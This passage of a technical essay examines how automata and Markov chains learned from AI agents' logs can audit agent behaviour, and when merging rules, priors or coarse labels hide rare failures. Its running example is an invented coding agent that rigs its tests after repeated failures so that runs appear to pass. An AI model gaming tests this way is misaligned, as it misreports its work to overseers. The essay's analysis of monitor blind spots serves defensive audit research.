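which is the length of a description of the automaton plus the length of the logs encoded with its help. The structure with the highest posterior is the one with the shortest total. This is the principle of minimum description length, and it turns any sensible way of writing down an automaton into a prior.

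The marginal likelihood penalises larger models even without a structure prior. If each model were scored at its best-fitting probabilities, the model with separate states would lead by 23.3 bits. Averaging over all possible values of the probabilities reduces that lead by 4.5 bits, because the larger model has one more unknown probability.

### What should an extra state cost?

Suppose the alphabet has 25 labels and the automaton about 20 states. Stolcke and Omohundro's structure prior gives a model lower probability the more bits it takes to list the model's contents. For a probabilistic automaton, specifying an arrow's label takes $\log_2 25 = 4.64$ bits and specifying its destination takes $\log_2 20 = 4.32$, or about 9 bits per arrow. The merged state has two arrows, *edit-code* and *edit-tests*. The separate states have three between them, because *edit-code* leaves both. The extra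 arrow adds about 9 bits to the model's description but saves 18.8 bits in encoding the logs, so the posterior favors keeping the contexts separate by about 900 to 1.

The same automaton can also be written as a full table, with one row per state and a destination for every label, whether or not the logs use it. An extra state then adds a row of 25 entries at 4.32 bits each, or 108 bits. Because the logs are the same, the extra state still saves only 18.8 bits. The learner therefore merges the states, and the model no longer shows that the agent rigs its tests only after repeated failure.

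With more logs, the posterior would eventually favor keeping the states separate. Stolcke and Omohundro's shorter paper, *Inducing Probabilistic Grammars by Bayesian Model Merging*, points out that the posterior depends on absolute counts as well as proportions. If every trace appears a hundred times, a merge lowers the log-likelihood by a hundred times as much. With five times the coding agent's logs at the same rates, the separate states would fit better by 109.7 bits, just enough to offset the penalty for the full row.

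The 108-bit penalty seems hard to defend, though, because it comes from scoring one particular full table. Most of the extra row consists of entries that the logs never use, and tables that differ only in those entries fit the logs equally well. Keeping the states separate adds 24 unused entries, so summing the posterior over all such tables recovers about 104 bits and leaves a true penalty of about 4. *Probabilistic Deterministic Infinite Automata* (Pfau, Bartlett and Wood, 2010) uses a prior over full tables and does this sum by deleting every entry without a count.

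The prior on transition probabilities can do the same damage less visibly. Stolcke and Omohundro distinguish a narrow prior, which covers only the arrows in the structure, from a broad one, which gives every label some probability in every state. The choice changes the marginal likelihoods, even with no charge for structure at all:

| Dirichlet prior | Bits in favour of keeping the states apart |
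|---|---|
| Narrow: weight 1 on each arrow in the structure | 28.7 |
| Weight 1 on each of the two kinds of edit | 18.8 |
| Broad: total weight 1, spread over 25 labels | 14.7 |
| Broad: weight 1 on each of 25 labels | −16.9 |

Under the narrow prior, the first-failure state has a single arrow with probability 1, so there is nothing to estimate. In the bottom row, a uniform prior over all 25 labels adds 25 imaginary observations to a state with only 20 real ones. The model then predicts behaviour in the third-failure state so badly that the learner pools that state with the first failures. An auditor who receives a Bayesian model of an agent should ask for the prior over labels as well as the structure prior.

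### What Stolcke and Omohundro's tests showed

One of Stolcke and Omohundro's test problems resembles the coding agent's. The strings begin and end with the same letter, *a* or *b*, with any number of *c*s in between, so the model has to store the first letter until the *c*s end. Their algorithm recovered the right structure from eight strings. The standard alternative, Baum-Welch, fits probabilities to a model of fixed size from a random starting point. It found a perfect structure in 2 of 10 runs with six states and in 3 of 10 runs with ten states.

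This success needed some help. Stolcke and Omohundro put a weight $\lambda$ on the prior and maximised

$$\lambda\log P(M)+\log P(X\mid M)$$

With $\lambda=0.16$, the algorithm behaved as if it had about 50 strings instead of eight. At $\lambda=1$, which is ordinary Bayesian inference, it merged the two contexts, so the model no longer distinguished strings that began with *a* from strings that began with *b*. This could be called a natural generalisation from so little data, as the paper notes, which is fair. But it also means that the unadjusted posterior was higher for a model that lost the context than for one that kept it. At $\lambda=0.016$, the model was only a compact record of the eight strings.

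An auditor could lower $\lambda$ to protect rare contexts. With the full-table prior, the coding agent's two states would stay separate at any $\lambda$ below about 0.17. But a low $\lambda$ counts every log entry several times, so states that differ only by chance also stay separate, and the posterior probabilities can no longer be taken literally.

Stolcke and Omohundro also noticed that some models with the wrong structure predicted new strings almost as well as the right one, because the long strings that would have exposed the error were improbable and hardly affected the average. Perplexity is a poor guide to rare failures for the same reason.

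The method worked outside toy problems. A speech system's word error rate was 40.6% with one pronunciation per word and 32.1% when it used alternative pronunciations learned by this method.

### One automaton or an average over many

Model merging returns a single automaton, ideally the one with the highest posterior. The full Bayesian answer is to let every structure make its prediction and weight each by its posterior:

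$$P(\text{next label}\mid X)=\sum_M P(M\mid X)\,P(\text{next label}\mid M,X)$$

Suppose a prior charged 20 bits for keeping the coding agent's states apart. The merged structure would win narrowly, with a posterior of 70% against 30%. Read alone, it puts the probability of a test edit after a third failure at 5/1,022, or 0.5%. (The counts include the prior's imaginary observations.) The average is

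$$0.30\times\frac{5}{22}+0.70\times\frac{5}{1022}\approx 7.2\%$$

which is still too low, since the observed rate is 20%, but it would catch an auditor's eye where 0.5% might not.

Averaging preserves a minority structure only in proportion to its posterior, which roughly halves with each bit of disadvantage. If the separate structure were ten bits behind, it would have a weight of about one in a thousand. Under the 108-bit penalty, its posterior is about $10^{-27}$, so averaging preserves practically none of it. Averaging therefore helps when the structures' posteriors are close, but it does not correct a bad prior.

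Strelioff and Crutchfield (2013), in *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes*, show how often the posterior leaves the choice between automata close. They generated sequences from known sources and computed the posterior probability of each of the 36,660 automata in a certain class with up to five states and a two-symbol alphabet. Their prior was proportional to $e^{-4n}$ for $n$ states, a penalty of 5.8 bits per state. For a simple two-state source, the correct structure had a posterior probability of 78.7% after 64 symbols and 99.998% after 16,384.

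The results were quite different for a source that no finite automaton of this kind can match. After 64 symbols, a two-state structure had 53% of the posterior and a one-state structure had 44%. After 16,384 symbols, the most probable structure had only 8.6%, and four others were about as probable. An agent that can write files and reread them is probably more like this second source, so it may never be possible to identify a single structure from its logs. Reporting only the most probable structure would hide that uncertainty.

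Listing every structure becomes impractical as the number of states grows. Even with only two labels, there are 36,660 structures with five states and about two billion with eight. Larger problems require sampling, in which a program visits structures with a frequency proportional to their posterior probability.

Pfau and colleagues' sampler for probabilistic automata picks one arrow, proposes a new destination and recomputes the marginal likelihood. It accepts the change if the marginal likelihood rises, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new marginal likelihood to the old. Redirecting one arrow can send much of the logs along different paths, so each proposal may require a recount.

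They trained it on about 10,000 characters of *Alice in Wonderland*. An average over 3,500 samples had a perplexity of 5.13 on new text, against 5.46 for the single best automaton. On mouse DNA, with 150,000 training symbols, both had a perplexity of 3.72. This is the cleanest comparison of the two approaches because both use the same type of model. It suggests that averaging sometimes helps and sometimes makes no difference. The sampler ran for 15,000 rounds on the text before they used any of its output, and each prediction then used thousands of automata with about 366 states each.

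*Marginalizing Out Transition Probabilities for Several Subclasses of PFAs* (Shibata and Yoshinaka, 2012) describes the Gibbs sampler that won PAutomaC. The sampler uses automata in which a state and a label need not determine the next state, so the path of a trace through the states is unknown. It assigns a state to every position in every trace. It then redraws these states at random, one at a time, favouring states that agree with the counts from the rest of the logs. It needs no explicit transition probabilities, because the Dirichlet formula has already averaged over them. After many rounds, the program saves several sets of counts and averages their predictions.

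Verwer, Eyraud and de la Higuera (2013) report in *PAUTOMAC* that the sampler came within 0.1 of the best possible perplexity on every problem. It isn't clear how much of this was due to averaging, since the sampler's automata were also more expressive than those of the merging methods. On problems with a deterministic hidden model, an entry based on Alergia did slightly better. The sampler also needed far more computing power than the runner-up, partly because the team chose the number of states and the prior weight $\beta$ by repeated trials on held-out data.

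That weight matters for rare states. If $C$ is the count for one transition, out of $C_i$ from its state, the sampler's estimate in a model with $A$ labels and $N$ states is

$$\frac{C+\beta}{C_i+AN\beta}$$

With 25 labels, 20 states and $\beta=1$, the prior adds 500 imaginary observations to every state. This lowers the estimated probability of a test edit after a third failure, summed over all destinations, from 20% to 24/520, or 4.6%. With $\beta=0.01$ it is 16.8%. The value of $\beta$ is chosen by how well it predicts held-out data overall, so 20 visits among thousands have little effect on the choice.

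An auditor can't read 3,500 diagrams, but can count how many have the *edit-tests* arrow leaving only the third-failure state. The share that do estimates the posterior probability that the context is real. A context with a posterior of 30% should appear in roughly 1,000 of the 3,500 samples, and one with a posterior of 0.1% in three or four, though the sampler may miss it entirely.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *De-Linearizing Agent Traces*, have applied a similar idea to AI agents. From traces of agents that set up cloud servers, they sample possible sets of rules about which action must come before which. They keep any rule with a posterior of at least one third, even if the sampler mostly leaves it out, because a missing rule can crash a run while a superfluous one only slows it down. An auditor's costs are lopsided in the same way, and would justify a lower cut-off. The 30% context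 above would narrowly fail theirs. (Li and colleagues learn only from successful traces, so their models are no guide to failures.)

### When the logs contain no failures

With 4 test edits in 20 third failures, three of the four transition priors compared earlier kept the contexts apart. For a failure that has never happened, the logs do much less to correct the prior. After 1,000 first failures without a test edit, compare two priors on what the agent does next:

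| | Weight 1 on each of two kinds of edit | Total weight 1, spread over 25 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | (0 + 1) / (1,000 + 2) | (0 + 0.04) / (1,000 + 1) |
| Probability of a test edit | 1 in 1,002 | 1 in 25,025 |
| Chance of at least one in the next 1,000 | 50% | 2.7% |

An auditor with the first prior would expect to see the failure soon, and one with the second would not. The chance of 1,000 clean cases would be 90% if the true rate were 1 in 10,000, and 99.9% if it were 1 in a million. Both rates fit the logs almost equally well, so the posterior odds between them are nearly the same as the prior odds, and the auditors would still disagree. Under either prior, though, the logs leave less than a 1% chance that the true rate exceeds 1 in 200.

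A prior on structure can push the estimate even lower. Suppose the prior gives equal probability to the first-failure state having an *edit-tests* arrow and having none. The probability of seeing 1,000 code edits is 1 if there is no arrow, and 1/1,001 if there is one with a uniform prior on its probability. The posterior probability that the arrow exists is then 1/1,002, and the averaged probability of a test edit is about one in a million. The most probable automaton has no such arrow, so it gives a test edit a probability of zero. An auditor who quotes any of these figures should state the prior too, or report only the upper limit.

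## What do automata learned from AI agents' logs look like?

Most automata learned from real agents are small enough to print on one page. Their size depends mainly on the choice of labels, and in the largest study the number of labels exactly determines the number of states.

### One state per label

Cho and colleagues learned automata from twelve public datasets of agent traces. The agents repair code, browse the web, operate desktop computers and phones, and serve customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Each dataset has 184 to 8,337 traces and an alphabet of 6 to 42 labels.

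Their learner builds a prefix tree, then merges all the states that the same label leads into, without testing whether what follows them is compatible. The result is a directly-follows automaton, which has one state per label plus a start state and records only which label has followed which. Process mining, a field that reconstructs business procedures from event logs, has long used diagrams of this kind. A final step deletes most transitions that occur only once in the logs, including some that an auditor would want to keep.

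For the five short runs of the coding agent, the automaton before that final step looks like this:

| State | Visits | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| start | 5 | edit-code 5 |
| edit-code | 10 | pass 4, fail 6 |
| fail | 6 | edit-code 5, edit-tests 1 |
| edit-tests | 1 | pass 1 |
| pass | 5 | end 5 |

The directly-follows automaton has five states, one for each of the four labels and one for the start, compared with twelve in the prefix tree. When the learner merged states by their continuations, it joined the start with the failures, so a run could begin with an edit to the tests. The directly-follows automaton avoids that mistake because the start has its own state. But all six failures share a state, so the probability of a test edit is 1/6 after both a first failure and a third. More logs would improve this estimate but would never separate the failures, because the merging rule ignores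 continuations.

Cho and colleagues prove that the number of states always equals the size of the alphabet plus one, so choosing the alphabet with this method amounts to choosing the states. This explains why their alphabets of 6 to 42 labels produced automata with 7 to 43 states. It also explains why five random splits of the data gave the same number of states each time, as long as every label appears in each training set.

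Cho and colleagues call the automaton "provably minimal" in their conference abstract, but in the full paper they claim only that it is compact. It can have more states than necessary. For example, two tools that always return the same kind of output get separate states, although one state would accept the same continuations.

The diagrams are easy to read. When the labels record only each message's sender and type, the airline agent's automaton has six states and two loops. In one loop, the agent calls a tool and receives the result, two to eight times per run. In the other, it writes to the customer and the customer replies.

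### Size and fitness

Cho and colleagues compared their automata with those from older methods. These are the numbers of states for seven of the datasets:

| Dataset | Agent's work | Traces | Labels | One state per label | Alergia | K-tails, k = 1 | K-tails, k = 2 | RPNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Odyssey | phone apps | 7,735 | 6 | 7 | 24 | 70 | 803 | 21,255 |
| SWE-smith | code repair | 500 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 23 | 54 | 11,631 |
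| ATBench | safety tests | 1,000 | 14 | 15 | 15 | not given | not given | 899 |
| SWE-agent | code repair | 2,000 | 24 | 25 | 35 | 75 | 333 | 59,510 |
| WebArena | web browsing | 8,337 | 24 | 25 | 149 | 25 | 164 | 382 |
| AgentNet | desktop software | 5,000 | 24 | 25 | 45 | 25 | 1,544 | 62,495 |
| τ²-bench telecom | customer service | 1,824 | 42 | 43 | 75 | 211 | timed out | 63,897 |

The RPNI column is misleading. Without negative examples, textbook RPNI would merge everything into one state, as EDSM did in the same comparison. Cho and colleagues wrote their own version, which leaves the prefix tree nearly intact, and they stopped it after two minutes on most datasets. The 3,036-to-1 compression on GUI-Odyssey is therefore mostly a comparison with an unmerged tree.

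Alergia is a fairer comparison. In the variant that Cho and colleagues used, every state has a label and only states with the same label can merge, so Alergia also can't return fewer states than the size of the alphabet plus one. It returned that minimum on SWE-smith and ATBench. Either the history before the last label makes no difference to the next label in those datasets, or Alergia had too few visits to detect the difference. On SWE-agent it kept ten extra states, where the same last label led to different continuations. Cho and colleagues treat such states as a drawback, but they may be the most useful part of the model for an auditor, because the model can only represent a context like "third failure in a row" with an extra state.

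The directly-follows automata reached a replay fitness of at least 0.997 on traces that the learner had not seen. This is a weak result, because replay succeeds whenever each pair of neighbouring labels has occurred somewhere in the training logs. EDSM's single-state automaton, which accepts everything, scored 1.000. On SWE-agent, fitness reached 0.99 after 240 training traces, but labels for rare commands kept appearing until about the 1,200th, so a model can replay 99% of the steps while lacking some of the agent's rarer actions.

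A useful automaton must also reject some traces. Cho and colleagues' automata rejected every random trace and at least 99.9% of real traces whose steps had been shuffled. But long random traces are easy to reject. The SWE-agent automaton has 51 arrows for 576 possible pairs of labels, so a random trace of just ten steps has almost no chance of using only permitted pairs.

Smaller changes are harder to detect. When Cho and colleagues deleted a single step from telecom traces, the automaton still accepted 39% of the altered traces, so replay might well not reveal that an agent skipped a required check.

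The customer-service traces came from four language models of early 2025 (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). One automaton built from all four models' traces replayed each model's traces perfectly, and Cho and colleagues infer that the harness shapes the diagram more than the language model does. That test was almost certain to succeed, because the automaton had learned from every model it was tested on. Better evidence comes from automata built on one model's traces and tested on another's, which averaged a fitness of 0.962 to 0.990. The inference seems right about the arrows, since the harness dictates many of them (a tool's output has to follow a tool call), but it doesn't extend to the probabilities, which differed between models. After a change of language model, an auditor could therefore see almost the same diagram but a quite different failure rate.

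### Predicting the next step

A probabilistic automaton can also predict the next label. Cho and colleagues score these predictions by cross-entropy, the average number of bits needed to encode the label that actually came next:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\hat p(q_i,a_i)}$$

where $n$ is the number of steps and $\hat p(q_i,a_i)$ is the estimated probability of label $a_i$ at step $i$, given the automaton's state $q_i$ just before it. Lower is better. Over five datasets, the directly-follows automata averaged 0.93 bits, about as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely labels. Predicting from the overall frequency of each label took 2.44 bits, equivalent to between five and six equally likely labels. RPNI did worse still, at 3.40 bits, because most of its thousands of states had too few visits for a reliable estimate.

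A bigram model, which predicts each label from the one before it, does as well as the automaton at next-step prediction. The two agreed to within 0.0009 bits on all twelve datasets, as expected, because the automaton's state is just the last label.

For coding agents, the last label carries even less information than one might expect. In the SWE-agent traces, half of all visits are to a single state that represents messages sent to the language model. These messages mostly contain the output of the agent's last command. The agent chooses its next command from this state, so at nearly every decision the automaton has no record of which command the agent just ran. The other half of the steps, from a command to its output, are almost certain. The average of 1.07 bits per step on this dataset is therefore probably about 2 bits per real decision, equivalent to a choice among four equally likely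 options.

More history helps predict the next label. On SWE-agent, the uncertainty about the next label is 1.06 bits given one previous label and 0.80 bits given two, and a third barely reduces it. A small neural network that could use the last 50 labels reached 0.51 bits, though on a different split of the data. Some of this agent's behaviour seems to depend on events much further back than one step.

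Like perplexity, though, this average hides rare contexts. Joining the invented coding agent's first and third failures adds only 0.023 bits per failure, too little to notice in an average of about one bit.

Cho and colleagues also gave the automaton's contents to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, and asked it to predict the agent's next action. They compared this with Agent Workflow Memory, a method that supplies common sequences of steps from successful runs. Accuracy was higher with the automaton on all eight datasets, and the difference was statistically significant on six. On WebArena, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 81.2%, but on the airline data it rose only from 56.5% to 57.3%.

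The 100% accuracy on SWE-smith is hard to believe. A simple program that always picked the most frequent next label also scored 100%, which would mean there was no uncertainty about the next label. But the same paper reports 0.63 bits of uncertainty on SWE-smith, and the neural network got only 86% right. The tests may have used different labels.

The language model's accuracy depended heavily on how the automaton was presented. On the retail data, accuracy was 27.6% with only the run so far. Writing out the whole automaton, which is probably what an auditor would ask for, raised it to 52.2%, no better than the 52.9% with Agent Workflow Memory, a list of successful workflows. Accuracy reached 65.1% when the prompt gave only the probabilities for the current state and the fifteen most common continuations, though this figure is somewhat flattering because Cho and colleagues chose the format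 on this dataset.

### Labels from a language model, states from Alergia

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical compatibility test and an alphabet generated by a language model. Its agent tests computer security by trying to gain administrator rights on deliberately vulnerable Linux machines. The agent used the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash and ran 20 times on each of 12 machines, with at most 20 steps per run.

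The same language model then labelled the traces in three stages:

1. It read the runs in batches and proposed categories for the agent's actions and for the machine's responses. A response category records how useful the response was and what it concerned.
2. It merged categories that meant the same thing.
3. It went through each run again and gave every step a pair of labels, one for the action and one for the response.

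The program also marked the last step of each run as a success or a failure. Alergia, in the AALpy library, then learned a separate Markov chain for each machine.

The resulting chains are larger than most of Cho and colleagues' automata, even though they come from far fewer logs. One has 57 states and another has 41. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reduced each to seven states for explanation by removing or combining states, and they warn that this can hide important steps.

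Lopez-Miguel and colleagues say that one advantage of Alergia is that it can find hidden states in the agent's decision-making that the labels alone do not show. It had little chance to do so in this experiment, because twenty runs of at most 20 steps give at most 400 steps per machine, or about seven visits per state on average in the 57-state chain. At $\alpha = 0.05$, Alergia's test cannot separate two states that have fewer than eight visits each. Most of the 57 states probably exist because the language model produced many different labels.

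The chains still contain patterns that are hard to see in a single log. On one machine, after the agent found a weakness that gave it everything it needed, it used the weakness immediately in only 30% of cases and otherwise kept exploring. If all 20 runs reached that point once, 30% is six runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 54%. The chain also linked one kind of exploratory step to malformed commands, a link that a developer could investigate.

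To test whether the chains contain usable knowledge, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues turned them into advice for two much smaller language models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each small model attempted each of the 12 machines five times under every form of advice:

| Advice | Successes in 60 runs, 8B model | Successes in 60 runs, 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| Most common successful path in the chain | 1 | 7 |
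| Short strategy, written by a larger model from the chain | 5 | 7 |
| Longer guide, written by a larger model from the chain | 5 | 13 |
| One suggested step at a time | 17 | 23 |

In the last row, a program tracks the agent's position in the chain and suggests only the next action. With this help, the 14B model succeeded at least once on six of the 12 machines. The tracking helped the small models because they had trouble following plans of several steps.

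This is good evidence that the chains preserve the main route to success. It is weaker evidence for automata themselves, because the program also stored the concrete commands behind each label and warned against repetition and dead ends, and no group of runs received the same commands without the chain. The advice also concerned the same machines that the chains came from. A route to success worked in the logs, often many times, so its survival is little evidence that a harmful action that occurred once would also survive.

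### Chains that end in success or failure

In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Tran-Truong and Le use a Markov chain to estimate an agent's reliability. Their chain has two absorbing states, success and failure, which a run never leaves. They collect the probabilities of moving between the other states in a matrix $Q$, and the probabilities of going directly to success in a vector $R_\oplus$. For a run that starts in state $s_0$, the probability of eventual success is

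$$R_\infty = e_{s_0}^{\top} N R_\oplus,\qquad N=(I-Q)^{-1}$$

where $e_{s_0}$ selects the row for $s_0$. Each entry of $N$ is the expected number of visits to one state by a run that starts in another. The formula multiplies the expected visits to each state by the chance of going from there to success, then adds up the results.

The coding agent's five runs are a small example. In the directly-follows automaton above, if a run ends at either an honest pass or an edit to the tests, it has on average two code edits and 1.2 failures. The probability of an honest pass is then 2 × 4/10 = 0.8, and that of a test edit is 1.2 × 1/6 = 0.2. Both match the logs, where four runs passed honestly and one edited the tests. But the timing is wrong, because the automaton predicts that 10% of runs edit the tests right after a first failure, and none of the five did.

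Tran-Truong and Le's program, TraceToChain, describes each step by features such as the type of tool, whether the step is a retry, and any error code. It groups similar steps into clusters, which become the states. It adds one imaginary observation to every possible transition so no transition has a probability of zero.

The program reports an interval from the Dirichlet posterior and a bootstrap estimate of uncertainty for each probability. The bootstrap repeatedly resamples the traces with replacement and re-estimates the chain each time. Half of the posterior intervals were wider than about 11 percentage points, and the widest spanned 34. Even the narrowest, at about 3 points, was several times as wide as the coding agent's overall failure rate of 0.4%.

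Bootstrap and Dirichlet intervals usually agree, but they differ for steps that never appear in the logs. A bootstrap only resamples logged traces, so it never samples an unlogged step, and its interval for that step is very narrow however few logs there are. The Dirichlet interval stays wide until the state has many visits, so it is more useful to an auditor concerned about failures that have not happened yet.

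TraceToChain also checks whether a Markov chain suits the logs at all, and accepts the chain only if it passes two tests:

- A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the number of steps that successful runs took with the number the chain predicts.
- AIC compares the chain with a second-order chain, in which the next state depends on the last two states.

Both the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and AIC are needed to check whether a first-order chain fits the traces. Tran-Truong and Le generated 15 sets of traces from a second-order chain. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test accepted a first-order chain for all 15 sets, while AIC rejected it for all of them. On 30 sets generated from a first-order chain, the two tests together made no false rejections.

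Both tests could miss the coding agent's failure. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses only successful runs. The second-order chain depends on only the last two labels, which are *edit-code* and *fail* after both a first failure and a third. Distinguishing a third failure in a row from a second requires the last five labels. A chain can therefore pass the check and still put the test edits in the wrong context.

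Tran-Truong and Le used seven sets of synthetic traces, which they named after real agent frameworks and generated from absorbing Markov chains with some noise. When they fitted chains to half of the traces and tested them on the other half, the predicted probability of success by any given step was never off by more than 5.3 percentage points. The results show that the program can recover a chain from traces that were generated by one. They left raw logs from two well-known agent benchmarks for later work, so it is still unknown whether real agents' logs pass the checks.

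### Who chooses the labels

All of these models depend on the abstraction function. In the theory by Koohestani and colleagues, each abstraction function produces its own finite model of an agent, so the agent has no single correct one.

Cho and colleagues mostly label the agent's actions with the name of the tool. This takes little work and is repeatable, but it ignores what the agent did with the tool. In SWE-smith, for example, every shell command has the label "bash". For SWE-agent, they grouped 175 different commands into seven categories, such as search, edit and execute.

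A developer can instead define the states by hand. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a monitor whose configuration file lists the states and actions. For a code-repair agent, the states include understanding the bug, collecting information and trying a fix. The monitor learns a Markov decision process over these states while the agent runs. In one example, after forming a hypothesis, the agent searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls the other 25%. *ProbGuard* (2025) also uses hand-written states, built from conditions such as a fork being in the microwave while the microwave is on. Such conditions can describe a danger exactly, but somebody has to anticipate it. Koohestani names the manual work as a limitation of AgentGuard.

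Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026), in *TriCEGAR*, replace the handwork with a decision tree. The harness records variables at each step, such as the number of files written or whether the tests passed. The tree splits the recorded situations with yes-or-no conditions, called predicates, and each leaf becomes a state of the model. At each split it picks the predicate with the highest information gain, meaning the one that most reduces uncertainty about which tool the agent will call next:

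$$\mathrm{IG}=H(A)-\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,H(A\mid b)$$

Here $H(A)$ is the entropy, in bits, of the next tool call, and $n_b$ is the number of the $n$ situations that fall on side $b$ of the split.

This could suit the coding agent. If the harness records the number of failures in a row, the single predicate "more than two failures" captures the context that a directly-follows automaton loses. But among the 1,000 first and 20 third failures, the split reduces the uncertainty about which kind of edit comes next from 0.037 bits to 0.014, an information gain of only 0.023 bits. Predicates that separate common behaviours gain far more, and the tree stops splitting when the gain falls below the analyst's minimum. If the agent uses the same editing tool for code and tests, the next tool call is always the same and the gain is zero.

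Koohestani and colleagues tried the method on a simple program that reads and writes files, with 1,000 normal traces and 1,000 containing planted anomalies. The method raised many false alarms about unusual proportions of reads and writes, apparently because some states covered situations that differed too much. They plan a refinement step that would split such states but have not built it. Developers must still choose which variables to record.

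### How labels hide a failure before any merging

Suppose an agent deletes an old build folder in hundreds of runs, which is harmless, and in one run deletes customer data. It does both through the shell. Whether the two actions look different to the learner depends on the abstraction function:

| Abstraction function | When the two deletions get different labels or states |
|---|---|
| Tool name | Never, because both are shell commands |
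| Label from a language model | If the language model treats the target as important and does not merge the two categories as synonyms |
| Clusters of step features | If the features describe the target and the rare deletion doesn't fall into the larger cluster |
| Hand-written predicates | If somebody thought of this danger in advance |
| Learned predicates | If a recorded variable differs and the agent's next tool call usually differs too |

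If deleting customer data has the same label as another deletion, "shell command", every learning method returns the same model whether the agent deleted customer data once, a hundred times or never. A stricter compatibility test, a better prior or a million more traces would not help. Replay fitness would also be perfect, because the model can reproduce a shell command.

A language model is the most promising of these labellers for dangers that nobody has listed, because it reads both the command and its output. However, its second stage merges labels before any statistical test, and a label that occurs only once could easily be absorbed into a common one. The pipeline of Lopez-Miguel and colleagues automatically checks only the format of the labels. An auditor would also want a sample checked by hand, and would probably want the labelling done by a different language model from the one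 that produced the runs.

Cho and colleagues tested how much the detail of the labels matters. The coarsest alphabet recorded only who sent each message, which left two labels on SWE-agent and four on SWE-smith. The finer alphabets added the type of content, the action or the name of the tool. Replay fitness was at least 0.999 in every case. They also used AUROC to measure how well the models predicted failed tasks. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random failing run above a random sound one, so guessing scores 0.5. On SWE-agent, it was 0.663 with two labels and 0.659 with 18. On SWE-smith, it was 0.688 with four labels and 0.692 with finer ones. Coarser labels lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more on only four of the twelve datasets, all of which had been reduced to three labels or fewer.

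They conclude that the method is robust to the choice of labels. For an auditor, the result is closer to a warning, because a model that records only whose turn it is can have perfect fitness and predict ordinary failures about as well as a more detailed one. The auditor therefore can't use either score to judge whether the labels are good enough. Even the finest labels tested were only tool names, so no version distinguished an edit to the code from an edit to the tests, or one deletion from another.

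More detailed labels divide the same logs among more states, leaving less data for each. The security-testing chain has at most seven visits per state, which is already almost too few for its probabilities to mean much. An auditor can limit this problem by adding detail only where a difference could be harmful, for example by labelling deletions by what the agent deleted and giving all searches one label.

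The label for a run's outcome can hide a failure too. When the coding agent rigs its tests, the run ends with all 13 tests passing. A reliability model that takes its outcomes from the test results would count that run as a success, so the agent would appear more reliable the more often it cheated.

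## Do rare failures survive the merging?

Whether a rare failure survives depends mostly on the rule that decides which states to merge. Some rules keep the coding agent's third failure as a separate state with only 20 visits, while others merge it with the first failures. The model then describes an agent that rarely edits the tests but might do so after any failure. Merging alone cannot remove the four runs from the model entirely, but several common steps before and after merging can, and some researchers take those steps deliberately.

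### The coding agent under each rule

In the invented logs, the agent edited the tests after none of its 1,000 first failures and after 4 of its 20 third failures. Suppose that the learner compares the states for first and third failures directly and that nothing after the next edit affects the decision. The last four columns of this table are the four senses of survival:

| Rule | Calculation | Result | Trace accepted | Transition present | Context kept | Probability of a test edit after a third failure |
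|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alergia, α = 0.05 | difference 0.20, allowance 0.35 | merged | yes | yes | no | 0.4% |
| Likelihood ratio, α = 0.01 | statistic 32.3, p ≈ 10⁻⁸ | apart | yes | yes | yes | 20% |
| Likelihood ratio, α = 10⁻¹⁵ | the same | merged | yes | yes | no | 0.4% |
| AIC | 1 arrow saved, 16.1 units of fit lost | apart | yes | yes | yes | 20% |
| MDI, α = 0.05 | 0.016 lost per run | merged | yes | yes | no | 0.4% |
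| K-tails, k = 1 | only one state has an *edit-tests* arrow | apart | yes | yes | yes | 20%, if the model has counts |
| One state per label | both states follow *fail* | merged | yes | yes | no | 0.4% |
| Sink threshold of 25 | 20 visits | not printed | no | no | no | none |

Alergia's allowance for these two states is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\ln\tfrac{2}{0.05}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1000}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{20}}\right)\approx 0.347$$

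Nearly all of this threshold comes from the 20 visits. Even an unlimited number of first failures would bring it down to 0.30, still above the observed difference of 0.20. The agent would have to edit the tests after 7 of the 20 third failures for Alergia to keep the state, or after 9 with the stricter α of 0.005 that Cho and colleagues used. The logs of Lopez-Miguel and colleagues have only 20 runs per machine, so at α = 0.05, two states that every run visits once can differ by 60 percentage points and still pass Alergia's test.

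Alergia's test makes poor use of the evidence. If the true rate of test edits after a third failure were 0.4%, the chance of seeing four in 20 would be about one in a million. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every label, so its bound is wide enough for one that occurs half the time, whose observed share varies the most by chance. The share of a rare label varies much less, but Alergia's formula ignores this, so the test is weakest for the rare behaviour that an auditor cares about.

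The likelihood-ratio test and AIC do much better because they use the probabilities themselves. The first failures add nothing to the log-likelihood while they have their own state, since the agent always did the same thing. The comparison is then

$$4\ln\tfrac{4}{20}+16\ln\tfrac{16}{20}=-10.0\quad\text{(apart)},\qquad 4\ln\tfrac{4}{1020}+1016\ln\tfrac{1016}{1020}=-26.2\quad\text{(merged)}$$

Merging lowers the log-likelihood by 16.1 and removes only one arrow, so the states stay separate under AIC. The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the loss, 32.3, with one degree of freedom, which gives a p-value of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸. The test would therefore keep the states apart at a threshold of 0.01 but merge them at 10⁻¹⁵. Verwer and Hammerschmidt got their best score with a threshold as extreme as 10⁻¹⁵ in the experiment on server logs described below.

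MDI divides the same loss by the number of runs. With 1,000 runs, the loss is 0.016 per run, so MDI merges the states at α = 0.05 and keeps them separate at 0.01. If the auditor then adds 9,000 runs in which the tests passed the first time, the loss falls to 0.0016 per run, and MDI merges the states at 0.01 too. Logging more successful runs can therefore make the auditor lose the context of a failure, although the evidence for that context hasn't changed.

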